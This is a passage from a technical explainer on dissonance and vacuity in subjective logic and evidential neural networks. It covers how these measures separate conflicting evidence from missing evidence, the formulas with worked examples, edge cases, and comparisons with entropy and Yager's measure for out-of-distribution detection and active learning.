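# Dissonance: measuring conflicting evidence in neural network classifiers, and its use in detecting out-of-distribution inputs

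## Missing evidence and conflicting evidence in a classifier

Dissonance is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how evenly a classifier's evidence splits among competing classes. It comes from subjective logic, a formalism for reasoning with uncertain beliefs. Researchers usually report it with vacuity, which measures how much evidence is missing. A classifier can be unsure because its evidence conflicts or because it has too little evidence, and the class probabilities it outputs can look the same in both cases.

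A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can return 50% for each class because the evidence conflicts or because it is missing. If a picture shows an animal with a cat's ears and a dog's muzzle, many features support "cat" and about as many support "dog". If it shows a car, almost nothing supports either class, but the two probabilities still have to add up to 100%, so 50/50 is again a reasonable output. The car is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which means it comes from a source or class absent from the training data. The animal is an ambiguous in-distribution input, which means it is of a familiar kind but matches two classes fairly well.

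A user who knows which case applies can choose a suitable response. With the look-alike, the user can take a second photograph or ask someone who knows animals. If the input is a car, the user can reject it and, if cars keep arriving, add a new class with its own training pictures. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, describe two tasks where confusing the two cases does harm. In active learning, a program picks the inputs that people should label next, and it should skip those that are merely ambiguous, since more data will not make them less ambiguous. In OOD detection, a system should not mistake an ambiguous but familiar input for a foreign one. This is harder in medical diagnosis and autonomous driving, because their data contain many noisy and ambiguous cases.

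Much of the literature describes this contrast using the older terms aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) illustrates them with a classifier of handwritten digits. A shape halfway between a 1 and a 7 should produce aleatoric uncertainty, and a picture of clothing should produce epistemic uncertainty. Vacuity corresponds fairly well to epistemic uncertainty, but surveys disagree about dissonance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a mixture that corresponds directly to neither type, while *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2022) classifies it as epistemic. The first view seems safer, since evidence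 can conflict because the picture is ambiguous or because the network has not yet learned to tell two classes apart, and more data can resolve only the second problem.

### What softmax and entropy leave out

Most classifiers end in a softmax layer. The network computes a raw score o_k for each of K classes, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(o_k) / Σ_j exp(o_j)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores. With two classes, scores of 0 and 0 give probabilities of 50/50, and so do scores of 10 and 10. If the size of the scores carried any information about the amount of support, softmax removes it.

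The usual summary of the resulting uncertainty is Shannon entropy, here divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1:

H = −(Σ_k p_k log p_k) / log K

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when every class has an equal share. A 90/10 split between two classes gives about 0.47. Because entropy depends only on the probabilities, two inputs with the same 50/50 output both score 1, whether the evidence behind them is missing or conflicting.

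In practice the car may not get 50/50. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, rotated an image of a 1. Their softmax network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high probability each time.

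Mukhoti and colleagues tested ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs in one experiment. They added artificial digits with several plausible labels to MNIST, trained networks on the mixture, and then tested them on pictures of clothing. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones well. For the clothing it took arbitrary values, and networks trained on the same data could give low, middling or high entropy for the same picture. High entropy therefore does not identify the reason for a network's uncertainty, and unfamiliar inputs do not reliably produce it.

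Researchers test uncertainty scores on two tasks, which Hendrycks and Gimpel studied together. Misclassification detection means using the score to find wrong predictions on in-distribution inputs, and OOD detection means using it to find inputs from outside that distribution. The common metric for both is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the score ranks a random positive case (such as a wrong prediction or an OOD input) above a random negative one. AUROC is 50% for random ranking and 100% for perfect ranking.

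AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when a classifier is far too confident on OOD inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel showed typeset letters to their digit classifier, its average confidence was 92%. Low confidence still detected the letters with an AUROC of 85%, because confidence on real digits was usually even higher. AUROC also depends on which inputs are compared. If nearly all the familiar test images are clear, confusing ambiguous inputs with OOD ones barely lowers a score's AUROC. Mukhoti and colleagues built their ambiguous digits because standard benchmarks don't reveal this fault.

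### Subjective logic

The terms belief mass, vacuity and dissonance predate their use in neural networks. Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*, dates the idea to 1996, when work on a doctoral project called for a formal way to represent trust. An opinion in subjective logic consists of a belief mass for each possible answer, a base rate for each (its probability before any evidence), and an uncertainty mass not assigned to any particular answer. The uncertainty mass is the main innovation over ordinary probabilistic logic. It has a precedent in Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a reasoner express "I do not know" by placing belief on the whole set of possible answers.

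Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, then examined how belief is distributed within an opinion. They call the uncertainty caused by insufficient or unreliable information vacuity. Dissonance arises when separate pieces of evidence support incompatible answers. In their example, Alice reports that a ball from an urn is red or blue, while Bob reports that it is green or black. Evidence is available, but the two reports contradict each other. Earlier work on subjective logic had considered how vacuity affects decisions, but had not considered dissonance.

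### From network outputs to belief masses

Sensoy and colleagues brought this scheme into deep learning with the evidential network, a classifier that outputs evidence for each class in place of softmax probabilities. The architecture hardly changes. The last layer passes its raw scores through a function that cannot go below zero, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, list softplus and the exponential as the other common choices. The result for class k is its evidence, e_k ≥ 0, and everything else follows by arithmetic:

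1. Add one to each evidence value: α_k = e_k + 1.
2. Add up the results: S = Σ_k α_k.
3. Divide each class's evidence by the sum to get its belief mass: b_k = e_k / S.
4. Divide the number of classes by the sum to get the vacuity: u = K / S.
5. Compute the expected probability of each class: p_k = α_k / S = (e_k + 1) / S.

Belief masses and vacuity always add up to 1. The belief masses sum to (Σ_k e_k) / S and the vacuity is K / S, so their total is (Σ_k e_k + K) / S. The numerator equals S, because S is the total evidence plus one for each class. Steps 3 to 5 also give p_k = b_k + u/K, so each class's expected probability is its belief mass plus an equal share of the vacuity. Because the two are added together, the probabilities alone don't show how much evidence is missing.

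The numbers α_k are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over class probabilities, with density

D(p | α) = (1 / B(α)) Π_k p_k^(α_k − 1)

where B(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. With two classes, one can picture a bag of bent coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. Parameters (1, 1) describe a bag in which every bias is equally common. Parameters (50, 50) describe a bag in which about 95% of the coins land heads between 40% and 60% of the time. A coin drawn blindly from either bag has an even chance of heads, but the second bag holds far more information about its coins.

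Adding one in step 1 is a convention. Gao and colleagues trace it to a prior weight, which the standard method sets equal to the number of classes and spreads evenly over them, though subjective logic does not require that value. They suggest reading e_k as the number of observations in favour of class k. This reading is helpful, but a network computes e_k from a single image rather than by counting observations, and later critics doubt that learned evidence should be called evidence.

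Applied to the cat-and-dog program, with invented evidence values, the steps give:

| Input | Evidence (cat, dog) | S | Belief masses | Vacuity | Expected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 98, 0 | 100 | 0.98, 0 | 0.02 | 0.99, 0.01 |
| Look-alike | 49, 49 | 100 | 0.49, 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Car | 0, 0 | 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Entropy is 1 for both the look-alike and the car, but their vacuity differs. Vacuity is the same for the clear cat and the look-alike because it depends only on the total amount of evidence. Dissonance distinguishes those two because it depends on how the belief masses compare with each other. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the ideal pattern, in which OOD inputs have high vacuity and low dissonance, while conflicting predictions have low vacuity and high dissonance.

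Real outputs can combine conflicting and missing evidence. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) describe a ten-class network that, given a photograph of a cat, assigned belief 0.35 to cat, 0.37 to dog and 0 to the other classes, with a vacuity of 0.28. These values imply that S is about 36 and that the network produced roughly 12.5 units of evidence for cat and 13 for dog. The uncertainty comes mostly from conflict, but a fair amount comes from missing evidence.

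Vacuity also depends on the number of classes, so values from problems with different numbers of classes should be compared with care. In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, 40 units of evidence for one class give S = 50 and a vacuity of 0.2. In a hundred-class problem, the same 40 units would give a vacuity of 100/140, or about 0.71. McNamara (2026) shows in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* that this dependence can inflate OOD results when the familiar and unfamiliar test sets have different numbers of answer options.

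### How training shapes the evidence

Nobody labels images with the right amount of evidence. The network gets only the correct class, and the loss function has to do the rest. Sensoy and colleagues tried three losses and preferred one that takes the squared error between the true label and the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. For one training example it comes to

L = Σ_k [ (y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k) / (S + 1) ]

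where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term punishes expected probabilities that miss the label. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, and it shrinks as total evidence grows.

By itself this loss tolerates evidence for wrong classes so long as the right class has more. The second ingredient is therefore a penalty on such evidence:

λ_t · KL[ D(p | α̃) ‖ D(p | 1, …, 1) ]

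KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The vector α̃ is α with the correct class's parameter reset to 1, so that only evidence for wrong classes remains. The penalty grows as this evidence moves the distribution away from the flat one, which represents total ignorance. The weight λ_t rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, which gives the network time to learn before the penalty reaches full strength. The penalty does not apply to evidence for the correct class, which, as McNamara notes, has no upper bound, and this can make a network overconfident.

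The penalty can train a network to report missing evidence when the evidence actually conflicts. Suppose that the look-alike is in the training set with the label "cat". The squared-error loss is about 0.51 with evidence (49, 49) and about 0.67 with no evidence, so it slightly favours conflict. But the penalty at full weight adds about 2.9 in the first case and nothing in the second, which makes the total loss much lower with no evidence. If annotators called such an animal a cat half the time and a dog half the time, the average loss would be lowest at roughly 0.12 units of evidence per class, a vacuity of 0.89. The network's output for what should be a clear example of conflict would then look much like its output for the car.

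This is by design. Sensoy and colleagues write that they want total evidence to shrink to zero for an example the network cannot classify correctly, and Pandey and colleagues describe high epistemic uncertainty at class boundaries as an intended effect of the penalty. A real network shares its weights among all inputs and will not reach the minimum for each one, so some conflict can survive training even though the standard loss does not encourage it. To address this, *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* (2019) added two terms to the loss, one to encourage vacuity on OOD examples and one to encourage dissonance on examples near class boundaries.

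Sensoy and colleagues first tested the evidential network by training it on MNIST digits and showing it letters, then by training it on five classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and showing it the other five. On familiar images, its accuracy was close to that of other methods (99.3% on the digits and 83% on the photographs). On unfamiliar images, its predictions were much closer to maximum entropy than theirs. The comparison used entropy because those methods do not measure vacuity. The results therefore showed that the network was unsure about the unfamiliar images, but not whether its evidence was missing or conflicting.

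## How dissonance is calculated and how it differs from entropy

The clear cat and the look-alike have the same vacuity and differ only in how their evidence divides between the two classes. Dissonance measures that division. Jøsang and colleagues published the definition in 2018. They credit Wang and Singh with an earlier version, called ambiguity, which covered only questions with two possible answers.

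### The formula

The calculation starts with pairs of classes. For two classes with belief masses b_i and b_j, the relative mass balance is

Bal(b_i, b_j) = 1 − |b_i − b_j| / (b_i + b_j)

Balance is 1 when the two classes have equal belief mass and 0 when only one of them has any. If one class has three times the mass of the other, balance is 0.5. Balance depends only on the ratio of the masses, so masses of 0.3 and 0.1 give the same balance as 0.03 and 0.01.

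Each class then gets an average of its balances with all its rivals. The average weights each rival by its belief mass, so a rival with hardly any support counts for little. Dissonance is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by the class's own belief mass:

diss = Σ_i b_i · [ Σ_{j≠i} b_j Bal(b_i, b_j) ] / [ Σ_{j≠i} b_j ]

As an algorithm that starts from the network's evidence:

1. Compute the belief masses b_k = e_k / S.
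2. Take a class i with some belief and add up the belief masses of all the other classes. If they come to zero, skip class i.
3. Otherwise, compute the balance between class i and each other class, multiply each balance by the other class's belief mass, and add up the products.
4. Divide by the sum from step 2 and multiply by b_i.
5. Repeat for every class and add up the results.

Ten classes make 45 pairs and a thousand classes make 499,500, which is still little work compared with running a large network.

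The 2018 paper's formula for belief masses in opinions with more than two classes needs a correction before use. It divides each class's evidence by the total evidence alone, so the belief masses add up to 1 and leave no room for vacuity. The divisor should be S, the total evidence plus the prior weight, as in the paper's two-class formula and in later papers for any number of classes.

### A worked example

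Suppose that a three-class network outputs evidence of 5 for class A, 3 for class B and 1 for class C. Then S = 9 + 3 = 12, and the vacuity is 3/12, or 0.25. The three balances are:

- A and B: 1 − 2/8 = 0.75
- A and C: 1 − 4/6 = 0.333
- B and C: 1 − 2/4 = 0.5

The weighted averages can use the evidence values directly, because S cancels out.

| Class | Belief mass | Average balance with rivals | Contribution |
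|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.417 | (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.333) / 4 = 0.646 | 0.269 |
| B | 0.250 | (5 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.708 | 0.177 |
| C | 0.083 | (5 × 0.333 + 3 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.396 | 0.033 |

The contributions add up to a dissonance of about 0.479. Class B has the highest average balance, but class A contributes the most because it has more belief.

The expected probabilities are 6/12, 4/12 and 2/12, so the entropy is about 0.921. This is close to the maximum, although class A has more evidence than B and C together. The entropy is this high partly because the vacuity is divided equally among the classes, which flattens the probabilities. If the probabilities were proportional to the evidence alone, 5:3:1, the entropy would be about 0.853.

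Entropy and dissonance can move in opposite directions. If the network had produced ten times as much evidence in the same ratio, (50, 30, 10), vacuity would fall to 0.03 and entropy to 0.863. Dissonance would rise to 0.618, because evidence would make up more of the opinion and would be just as conflicting as before.

### What the formula implies

The difference between two numbers equals their sum minus twice the smaller one. Balance therefore has a simpler form:

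Bal(b_i, b_j) = 2 min(b_i, b_j) / (b_i + b_j)

With two classes, each has only one rival, and dissonance reduces to

diss = 2 min(b_1, b_2)

The look-alike, with belief masses of 0.49 and 0.49, has a dissonance of 0.98. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use the same numbers in *Multifaceted Uncertainty Estimation for Label-Efficient Deep Learning* to illustrate an opinion with plenty of evidence but no clear decision. If the evidence were 97 for cat and 1 for dog, dissonance would be 0.02. The two-class formula also works for a network with more classes if only two of them receive belief. The cat photograph that Jeong and colleagues describe, with belief 0.35 in cat and 0.37 in dog, has a dissonance of 0.70.

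With more classes in play, it helps to separate the amount of evidence from its division. Let q_i be class i's share of the total evidence, so that b_i = (1 − u) q_i. Substituting this into the formula gives

diss = (1 − u) · E, where E = Σ_i q_i · [ Σ_{j≠i} q_j Bal(q_i, q_j) ] / (1 − q_i)

E measures evenness and depends only on the shares. Suppose we draw a unit of evidence at random, then draw another from the evidence for the other classes. E is the average balance between the two classes over many such draws. In the worked example, E is about 0.639, and multiplying it by 0.75 gives 0.479 again.

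E is an average of balances, so it cannot exceed 1. Vacuity and dissonance therefore add up to at most 1. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) prove this bound directly from the original formula in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*. Shi and colleagues give the maximum dissonance as 1 − 1/C, where C is S divided by the number of classes. This equals one minus the vacuity. Dissonance approaches 1 as equal evidence for every class grows without limit, but it stays below 1 for any finite amount of evidence.

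This makes dissonance depend on the number of classes, as vacuity does. Evidence of 45 for each of two classes gives a dissonance of 0.90 in a ten-class problem. In a thousand-class problem, S rises from 100 to 1,090, and the same evidence gives a dissonance of 0.08 and a vacuity of 0.92. A threshold chosen for one problem may therefore be useless in another with a different number of classes.

The bound still allows many combinations of vacuity and dissonance. At a vacuity of 0.5, dissonance can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, but at 0.9 it cannot exceed 0.1. *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* warns that high dissonance can occur even with high vacuity, which is true only within this limit. Vacuity and dissonance can also both be low, as they are for any clear prediction with plenty of evidence.

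### Monosonance, and belief in sets of classes

The part of the belief that does not count as dissonance has a name too. Jøsang and colleagues call it monosonance, and it is high when one class dominates. Its formula is the same as for dissonance, except that 1 − Bal replaces Bal:

mono = Σ_i b_i · [ Σ_{j≠i} b_j (1 − Bal(b_i, b_j)) ] / [ Σ_{j≠i} b_j ]

Adding the two formulas makes the balances cancel. Each fraction becomes 1, and what remains is the sum of the belief masses, which is 1 − u. So, as long as at least two classes have some belief,

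dissonance + monosonance + vacuity = 1

In the worked example, dissonance is 0.479, monosonance is 0.271 and vacuity is 0.25. A two-class opinion with little conflict, such as one based on evidence of 97 for one class and 1 for the other, has a dissonance of 0.02, a monosonance of 0.96 and a vacuity of 0.02.

The 2018 paper adds a normalising step that an ordinary classifier does not need. Subjective logic also allows belief in a set of answers, such as "x1 or x2". The dissonance formula then includes base rates, and a further quantity, consonance, is needed for belief in nested sets. In an example from Jøsang and colleagues, belief is 0.1 in x1, 0.1 in x2 and 0.6 in "x1 or x2", with a vacuity of 0.2. The raw dissonance, consonance and monosonance add up to about 1.05, which exceeds the total belief of 0.8. Scaling them down to sum to 0.8 gives 0.203, 0.175 and 0.422 respectively.

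Evidential networks assign belief only to single classes, which makes their dissonance harder to interpret. Subjective logic can also represent vagueness, as when a colour-blind observer sees that a ball is red or green, but not which. Jøsang and colleagues acknowledge that vagueness can be hard to tell apart from dissonance, which requires separate evidence for each answer. An evidential network cannot directly represent "a cat or a dog, but certainly not a horse". It can only assign evidence to each of the two animals or to neither. High dissonance may therefore mean that some features point to a cat and others to a dog, or that all the features fit both.

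### Where entropy and dissonance disagree

Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, describe dissonance in words as a shortage of evidence that clearly supports one belief, which could almost pass for a description of vacuity. Their examples are clearer. They compare three-class outputs with Dirichlet parameters of (50, 1, 1), (50, 50, 50) and (1, 1, 1). The table adds (2, 2, 2):

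| Dirichlet parameters | Evidence | Vacuity | Dissonance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 1, 1) | (49, 0, 0) | 0.06 | 0 | 0.17 |
| (50, 50, 50) | (49, 49, 49) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Entropy is 1 in three of the four rows. Zhao and colleagues prove that with no evidence, vacuity and entropy are both 1 and dissonance is 0. They also prove that when every class has the same large amount of evidence, entropy is still 1, while dissonance approaches 1 and vacuity approaches 0. The row for (2, 2, 2) lies between these extremes, with missing and conflicting evidence in equal parts. Entropy is 1 throughout this range, so it doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from each.

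Hu and colleagues call the triples "evidence measures", but their calculation treats them as Dirichlet parameters, which are one larger than the evidence. A reader who takes (1, 1, 1) in that row for evidence gets a vacuity of 0.5 instead of 1. *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* uses parameters in the same way. It gives correct dissonance values of 0.95 for (20, 20, 20) and 0.592 for (20, 20, 50), but the vacuity printed for the second, 0.33, should be 3/90, or 0.033. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) has a two-class version with parameters (1, 99), (50, 50) and (1, 1). These match the clear cat, the look-alike and the car, apart from the order of the classes.

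Dissonance alone cannot distinguish a confident prediction from an opinion with no evidence behind it. In the table, it is 0 for both the clear cat in the first row and the car in the last, so someone who accepted every prediction with low dissonance would accept both. Low dissonance only means that there is little conflict, so vacuity is also needed to measure the lack of evidence.

Entropy and dissonance also differ in how they handle ties. E reaches 1 whenever all the classes that have evidence have the same amount, whether there are two of them or ten. In a three-class problem, evidence of (45, 45, 0) and (30, 30, 30) both give a dissonance of 0.97, while entropy is 0.68 for the two-way tie and 1 for the three-way tie. With ten classes the gap is wider:

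| Evidence in a ten-class problem | Vacuity | Dissonance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 for each of two classes | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 9 for each of ten classes | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 27 for one class | 0.27 | 0 | 0.47 |

The two-way tie and the ten-way tie have the same vacuity and the same dissonance, so a user has to look at the belief masses to see how many classes are competing. Entropy can also mislead. The two-way tie has far lower entropy than the ten-way tie, and the same entropy as an opinion in which one class has all the evidence and nothing conflicts. A user who looked for conflict by picking out the highest entropies could therefore miss a strong two-way conflict, which is probably the most common kind in practice (cat or dog, 1 or 7).

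Because dissonance does not depend on how many classes compete, adding a weak competitor can lower it. Starting from (45, 45, 0) in the three-class problem, adding 5 units of evidence for the third class lowers dissonance from 0.97 to 0.86, while entropy rises from 0.68 to 0.80. Dissonance falls because the third class has much less evidence than the other two. Its balance with each of them is only 0.2, which pulls down the average. If the third class also reaches 45, dissonance rises to 0.98. Dissonance therefore measures how evenly the classes with evidence are matched.

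### Dissonance on softmax outputs

One can also apply the formula to an ordinary softmax classifier by using its probabilities as belief masses. Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so the vacuity u is 0 for every input, the factor 1 − u is always 1, and dissonance depends only on how even the probabilities are. Jøsang and colleagues note that an opinion that places all its belief on single answers is equivalent to a traditional probability distribution.

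Zhao and colleagues illustrate conflict with a four-class opinion that has belief 0.25 in each class and a vacuity of 0. Its dissonance is 1, which correctly describes strong, evenly divided evidence. But a softmax network can also return 0.25 for each class because the input provides no evidence for any of them, and the formula still gives 1. Similarly, the car in the cat-and-dog program gets a 50/50 output and a dissonance of 1, whereas an evidential network with no evidence would give 0. Any flat softmax output gets the maximum score whatever its cause, which is the fault that dissonance was supposed to correct.

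With two classes, dissonance calculated this way equals 2 min(p_1, p_2). It rises and falls with entropy, so both scores rank any set of inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. With more classes, the rankings can differ. For example, a ten-class output split 50/50 between two classes has a dissonance of 1 but an entropy of 0.30. This score might still be useful for finding inputs whose leading classes have similar probabilities, where errors are likely, but it contains no information about missing evidence.

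The same mistake is possible with an evidential network. Using its expected probabilities in the formula instead of its belief masses gives an input with no evidence a dissonance of 1.

Exponentiating a softmax network's raw scores gives positive numbers that resemble evidence, but the usual training loss does not directly constrain their total, which vacuity depends on. This is because adding the same constant to every score changes the total without changing the softmax output.

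### Opinions with evidence for only one class

The definition has a gap in the clear cat example, where the evidence is 98 for cat and 0 for dog. Dog is the only other class and its belief is 0, so the fraction in cat's term is 0/0.

Jøsang and colleagues set such fractions to 1. Cat then contributes its whole belief mass, so the clear cat gets a dissonance of 0.98, the same as the look-alike. If a single unit of evidence moves from cat to dog, dissonance drops to 0.02. This tiny change in the network's output moves the score across almost its whole range, and in the wrong direction, since there was no conflicting evidence before the change.

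The rule of 1 makes sense for monosonance because, as Jøsang and colleagues note, the dominant class's monosonance approaches its whole belief mass as a rival's belief shrinks towards zero. Dissonance approaches 0 in the same limit, so applying the rule to both formulas counts the belief twice. The clear cat picture then has a dissonance of 0.98, a monosonance of 0.98 and a vacuity of 0.02. The normalising step brings the total back to 1 by cutting dissonance and monosonance to 0.49 each, but a dissonance of 0.49 is still strange for a picture with no evidence for any other class.

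Later papers use 0 instead, but their wording does not fully resolve the 0/0 fraction that arises when only one class has belief. Hu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues set the balance of a pair to 0 if either class has no belief. The numerator was already 0 in this case, and the denominator is still 0. Zhao and colleagues set dissonance to 0 when all belief masses are zero. That case did not need a rule, because each class's term is multiplied by its own belief mass, so it is 0 whether 0/0 is set to 0 or 1. *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* sets 0/0 to 1 and also sets dissonance to 0 when all belief masses are zero. Taken literally, these rules still give the clear cat a dissonance of 0.98.

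Hu and colleagues describe (50, 1, 1) as having low dissonance, but the rule of 1 would give it 0.94. Skipping any class when all the other classes have zero belief, as the algorithm above does, gives 0, which matches both their description and the limit.

How much this matters depends on the network. A network that uses ReLU to produce evidence can output exact zeros, and should do so most often for its clearest inputs. The rule of 1 would then put the least conflicted predictions at the top of a dissonance ranking. The problem rarely arises with softplus or the exponential, which always give positive evidence, apart from rounding. Code that adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero also gives 0, though the programmer may not have considered the choice.

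### An older measure with the same name

Dempster–Shafer theory, which subjective logic builds on, has a different measure also called dissonance. Yager introduced it in 1983, in *Entropy and Specificity in a Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, and called it entropy. The name dissonance came later, and Maluf writes that researchers long took "the measure of dissonance" as the theory's measure of entropy.

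In this theory a mass function m distributes belief over sets of answers. The plausibility of a set A, written Pl(A), is the total mass of all the sets that share at least one answer with A. Yager's measure is

E_m = −Σ_A m(A) log Pl(A)

Yager derives dissonance from a formula for the conflict between two bodies of evidence, −log(1 − k), where k is the amount of mass on which they contradict each other. To measure conflict within one body of evidence, Yager compares it with a second that has all its mass on one set of possible answers, A. Here k is the first body's total mass on sets that do not overlap A, so 1 − k is the plausibility of A. Dissonance is the average of this conflict over all sets A, weighted by their mass in the first body.

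If all the mass is on single classes, the plausibility of each class equals its mass, because no two classes overlap. The formula then becomes −Σ m_k log m_k, which is Shannon entropy. Yager proves this as a theorem and uses it to justify the name. The measure is zero whenever every pair of sets with mass overlaps. For example, half the belief on "x1 or x2" and half on "x2 or x3" counts as no conflict, because x2 is in both sets.

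An evidential network's output fits this scheme if the vacuity goes on the set of all classes. The plausibility of a single class is then b_k + u, the plausibility of the full set is 1, and the measure becomes

E_m = −Σ_k b_k log(b_k + u)

Dividing by log K puts this score on the same scale as the others. It is 0 for an opinion with no evidence and 0.95 for parameters of (50, 50, 50), so it too distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence. It is also 0 for the clear cat example without a special rule, because the formula has no division and the plausibility of cat is 1.

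Dissonance and Yager's measure differ most when evidence is partial or classes are tied. For (2, 2, 2), dissonance is 0.5 but Yager's measure is only 0.18, because the large vacuity makes every class quite plausible. With ten classes and a vacuity of 0.1, dissonance is 0.9 for both a two-way and a ten-way tie, while Yager's measure is 0.23 for the two-way tie and 0.65 for the ten-way tie. Yager's measure equals entropy when applied to softmax probabilities, where vacuity is 0.

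*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022) places Yager's formula among those that capture only the conflict part of uncertainty. The other part is nonspecificity, which comes from belief in sets with more than one member. In *A Note on the Measure of Discord*, Klir and Parviz (2013) note that the proposed measures of conflict all reduce to Shannon entropy when the mass is on single answers, and that the disagreement is over which of them correctly extends entropy beyond that case.

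Discord, one candidate measure of conflict, becomes −Σ_k b_k log p_k on an evidential output. Divided by log K, it equals dissonance when all K classes tie. When only two of ten classes tie, with 45 units of evidence each, discord divided by log K is 0.30, while dissonance is 0.90. Klir and Parviz argue that discord mishandles overlapping claims. For example, the claim that Joe is a teenager should not count as conflicting with the stronger claim that he is between 15 and 17. They propose a replacement called strife.

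Jiroušek and Shenoy (2016), in *Entropy of Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, combine conflict and nonspecificity in one total by adding an entropy term to a nonspecificity term. They argue that having no evidence is more uncertain than knowing that all answers are equally likely, whereas entropy treats the two as equal. For a classifier, the nonspecificity term divided by log K is exactly the vacuity. With both terms divided by log K, the total is 2 for an opinion with no evidence and 1 for an even split with no vacuity. The total therefore separates these two cases, but it doesn't always show what caused an intermediate value.

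Dezert and Tchamova (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Measures of Uncertainty of Basic Belief Assignments*, set out four requirements for a satisfactory measure of total uncertainty. It must be zero when all belief is on one answer, agree with Shannon entropy when belief is assigned only to single answers, be highest when there is no evidence, and have a maximum that grows with the number of possible answers. Dissonance meets only the first requirement, and fails even that under the rule of 1. This is a fair objection to using dissonance as a measure of total uncertainty. But a measure of conflict has to be low when there is no evidence, and vacuity covers that case separately. The failure to agree with Shannon entropy is more debatable, since it comes from giving a two-way tie the same score as a ten-way tie.

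Yager's measure and the one from subjective logic are both called dissonance, which can cause confusion. Guo and colleagues use the name for both in one survey. The formulas are easy to tell apart because Yager's contains a logarithm of plausibilities and the subjective logic formula contains balances between pairs of classes.

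## Active learning: dividing entropy into missing and conflicting evidence

Active learning is a way of training a classifier with few labels. A program trains the classifier on a small labelled set and scores a large pool of unlabelled examples. A person labels the example with the highest score, and the program retrains the classifier. This cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out. Active learning is most useful when labelling requires an expert, as in medicine and biology.

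Active learning usually selects points to label by their entropy, on the reasoning that a label helps most where the classifier is least sure. Shi and colleagues show the weakness of this with a two-dimensional example in which each of three classes has a main cluster of 750 points and a small cluster of 50 some distance away. They trained a softmax network on nine labelled points, and it misclassified all three small clusters with low entropy. Entropy was high between the main clusters, so selection by entropy would have kept choosing points there while the small clusters stayed misclassified. A better-trained network gave the small clusters high entropy too, but ranking by entropy still would not have put them ahead of the points in the middle. Shi and colleagues propose using vacuity to find the small clusters first, then dissonance to refine the boundaries.

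### What the entropy theorem proves

Shi and colleagues write that they "formally decompose" entropy into vacuity and dissonance. A reviewer of Shi and colleagues warned that readers could take this to mean that entropy equals the sum of the two. The theorem is much narrower. It assumes that belief goes only to single classes, that every class has a base rate of 1/K, and that the prior weight is K. With S written as CK, it has two parts:

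1. If S = K, an opinion has maximum entropy exactly when it has maximum vacuity.
2. As C grows without limit, an opinion has maximum entropy exactly when it has maximum dissonance.

The first part is true but trivial, because S = K means there is no evidence, and only one opinion has none. The second part holds in only one direction when there are three or more classes. Equal evidence for every class pushes both entropy and dissonance towards 1. But a tie between just two classes also pushes dissonance towards 1, and in a ten-class problem entropy then approaches only 0.30. The proof wrongly assumes that maximum dissonance requires equal evidence for all classes.

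There is one case where the sum works exactly. If every class has the same evidence, entropy is 1, vacuity is K/S and dissonance is 1 − K/S. For other opinions the sum can be too low or too high, as some of the earlier examples show:

| Evidence | Vacuity + dissonance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 3, 1) | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| (98, 0) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 45 for each of two classes out of ten | 1 | 0.47 |

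The decomposition identifies two situations in which entropy reaches its maximum, but it is not an equality or an approximation with a known error. Shi and colleagues add that high entropy comes from missing evidence or from strong conflict "but not both". This is too strong, because evidence of (1, 1, 1) gives maximum entropy with vacuity and dissonance both equal to 0.5.

### Training with anchor samples

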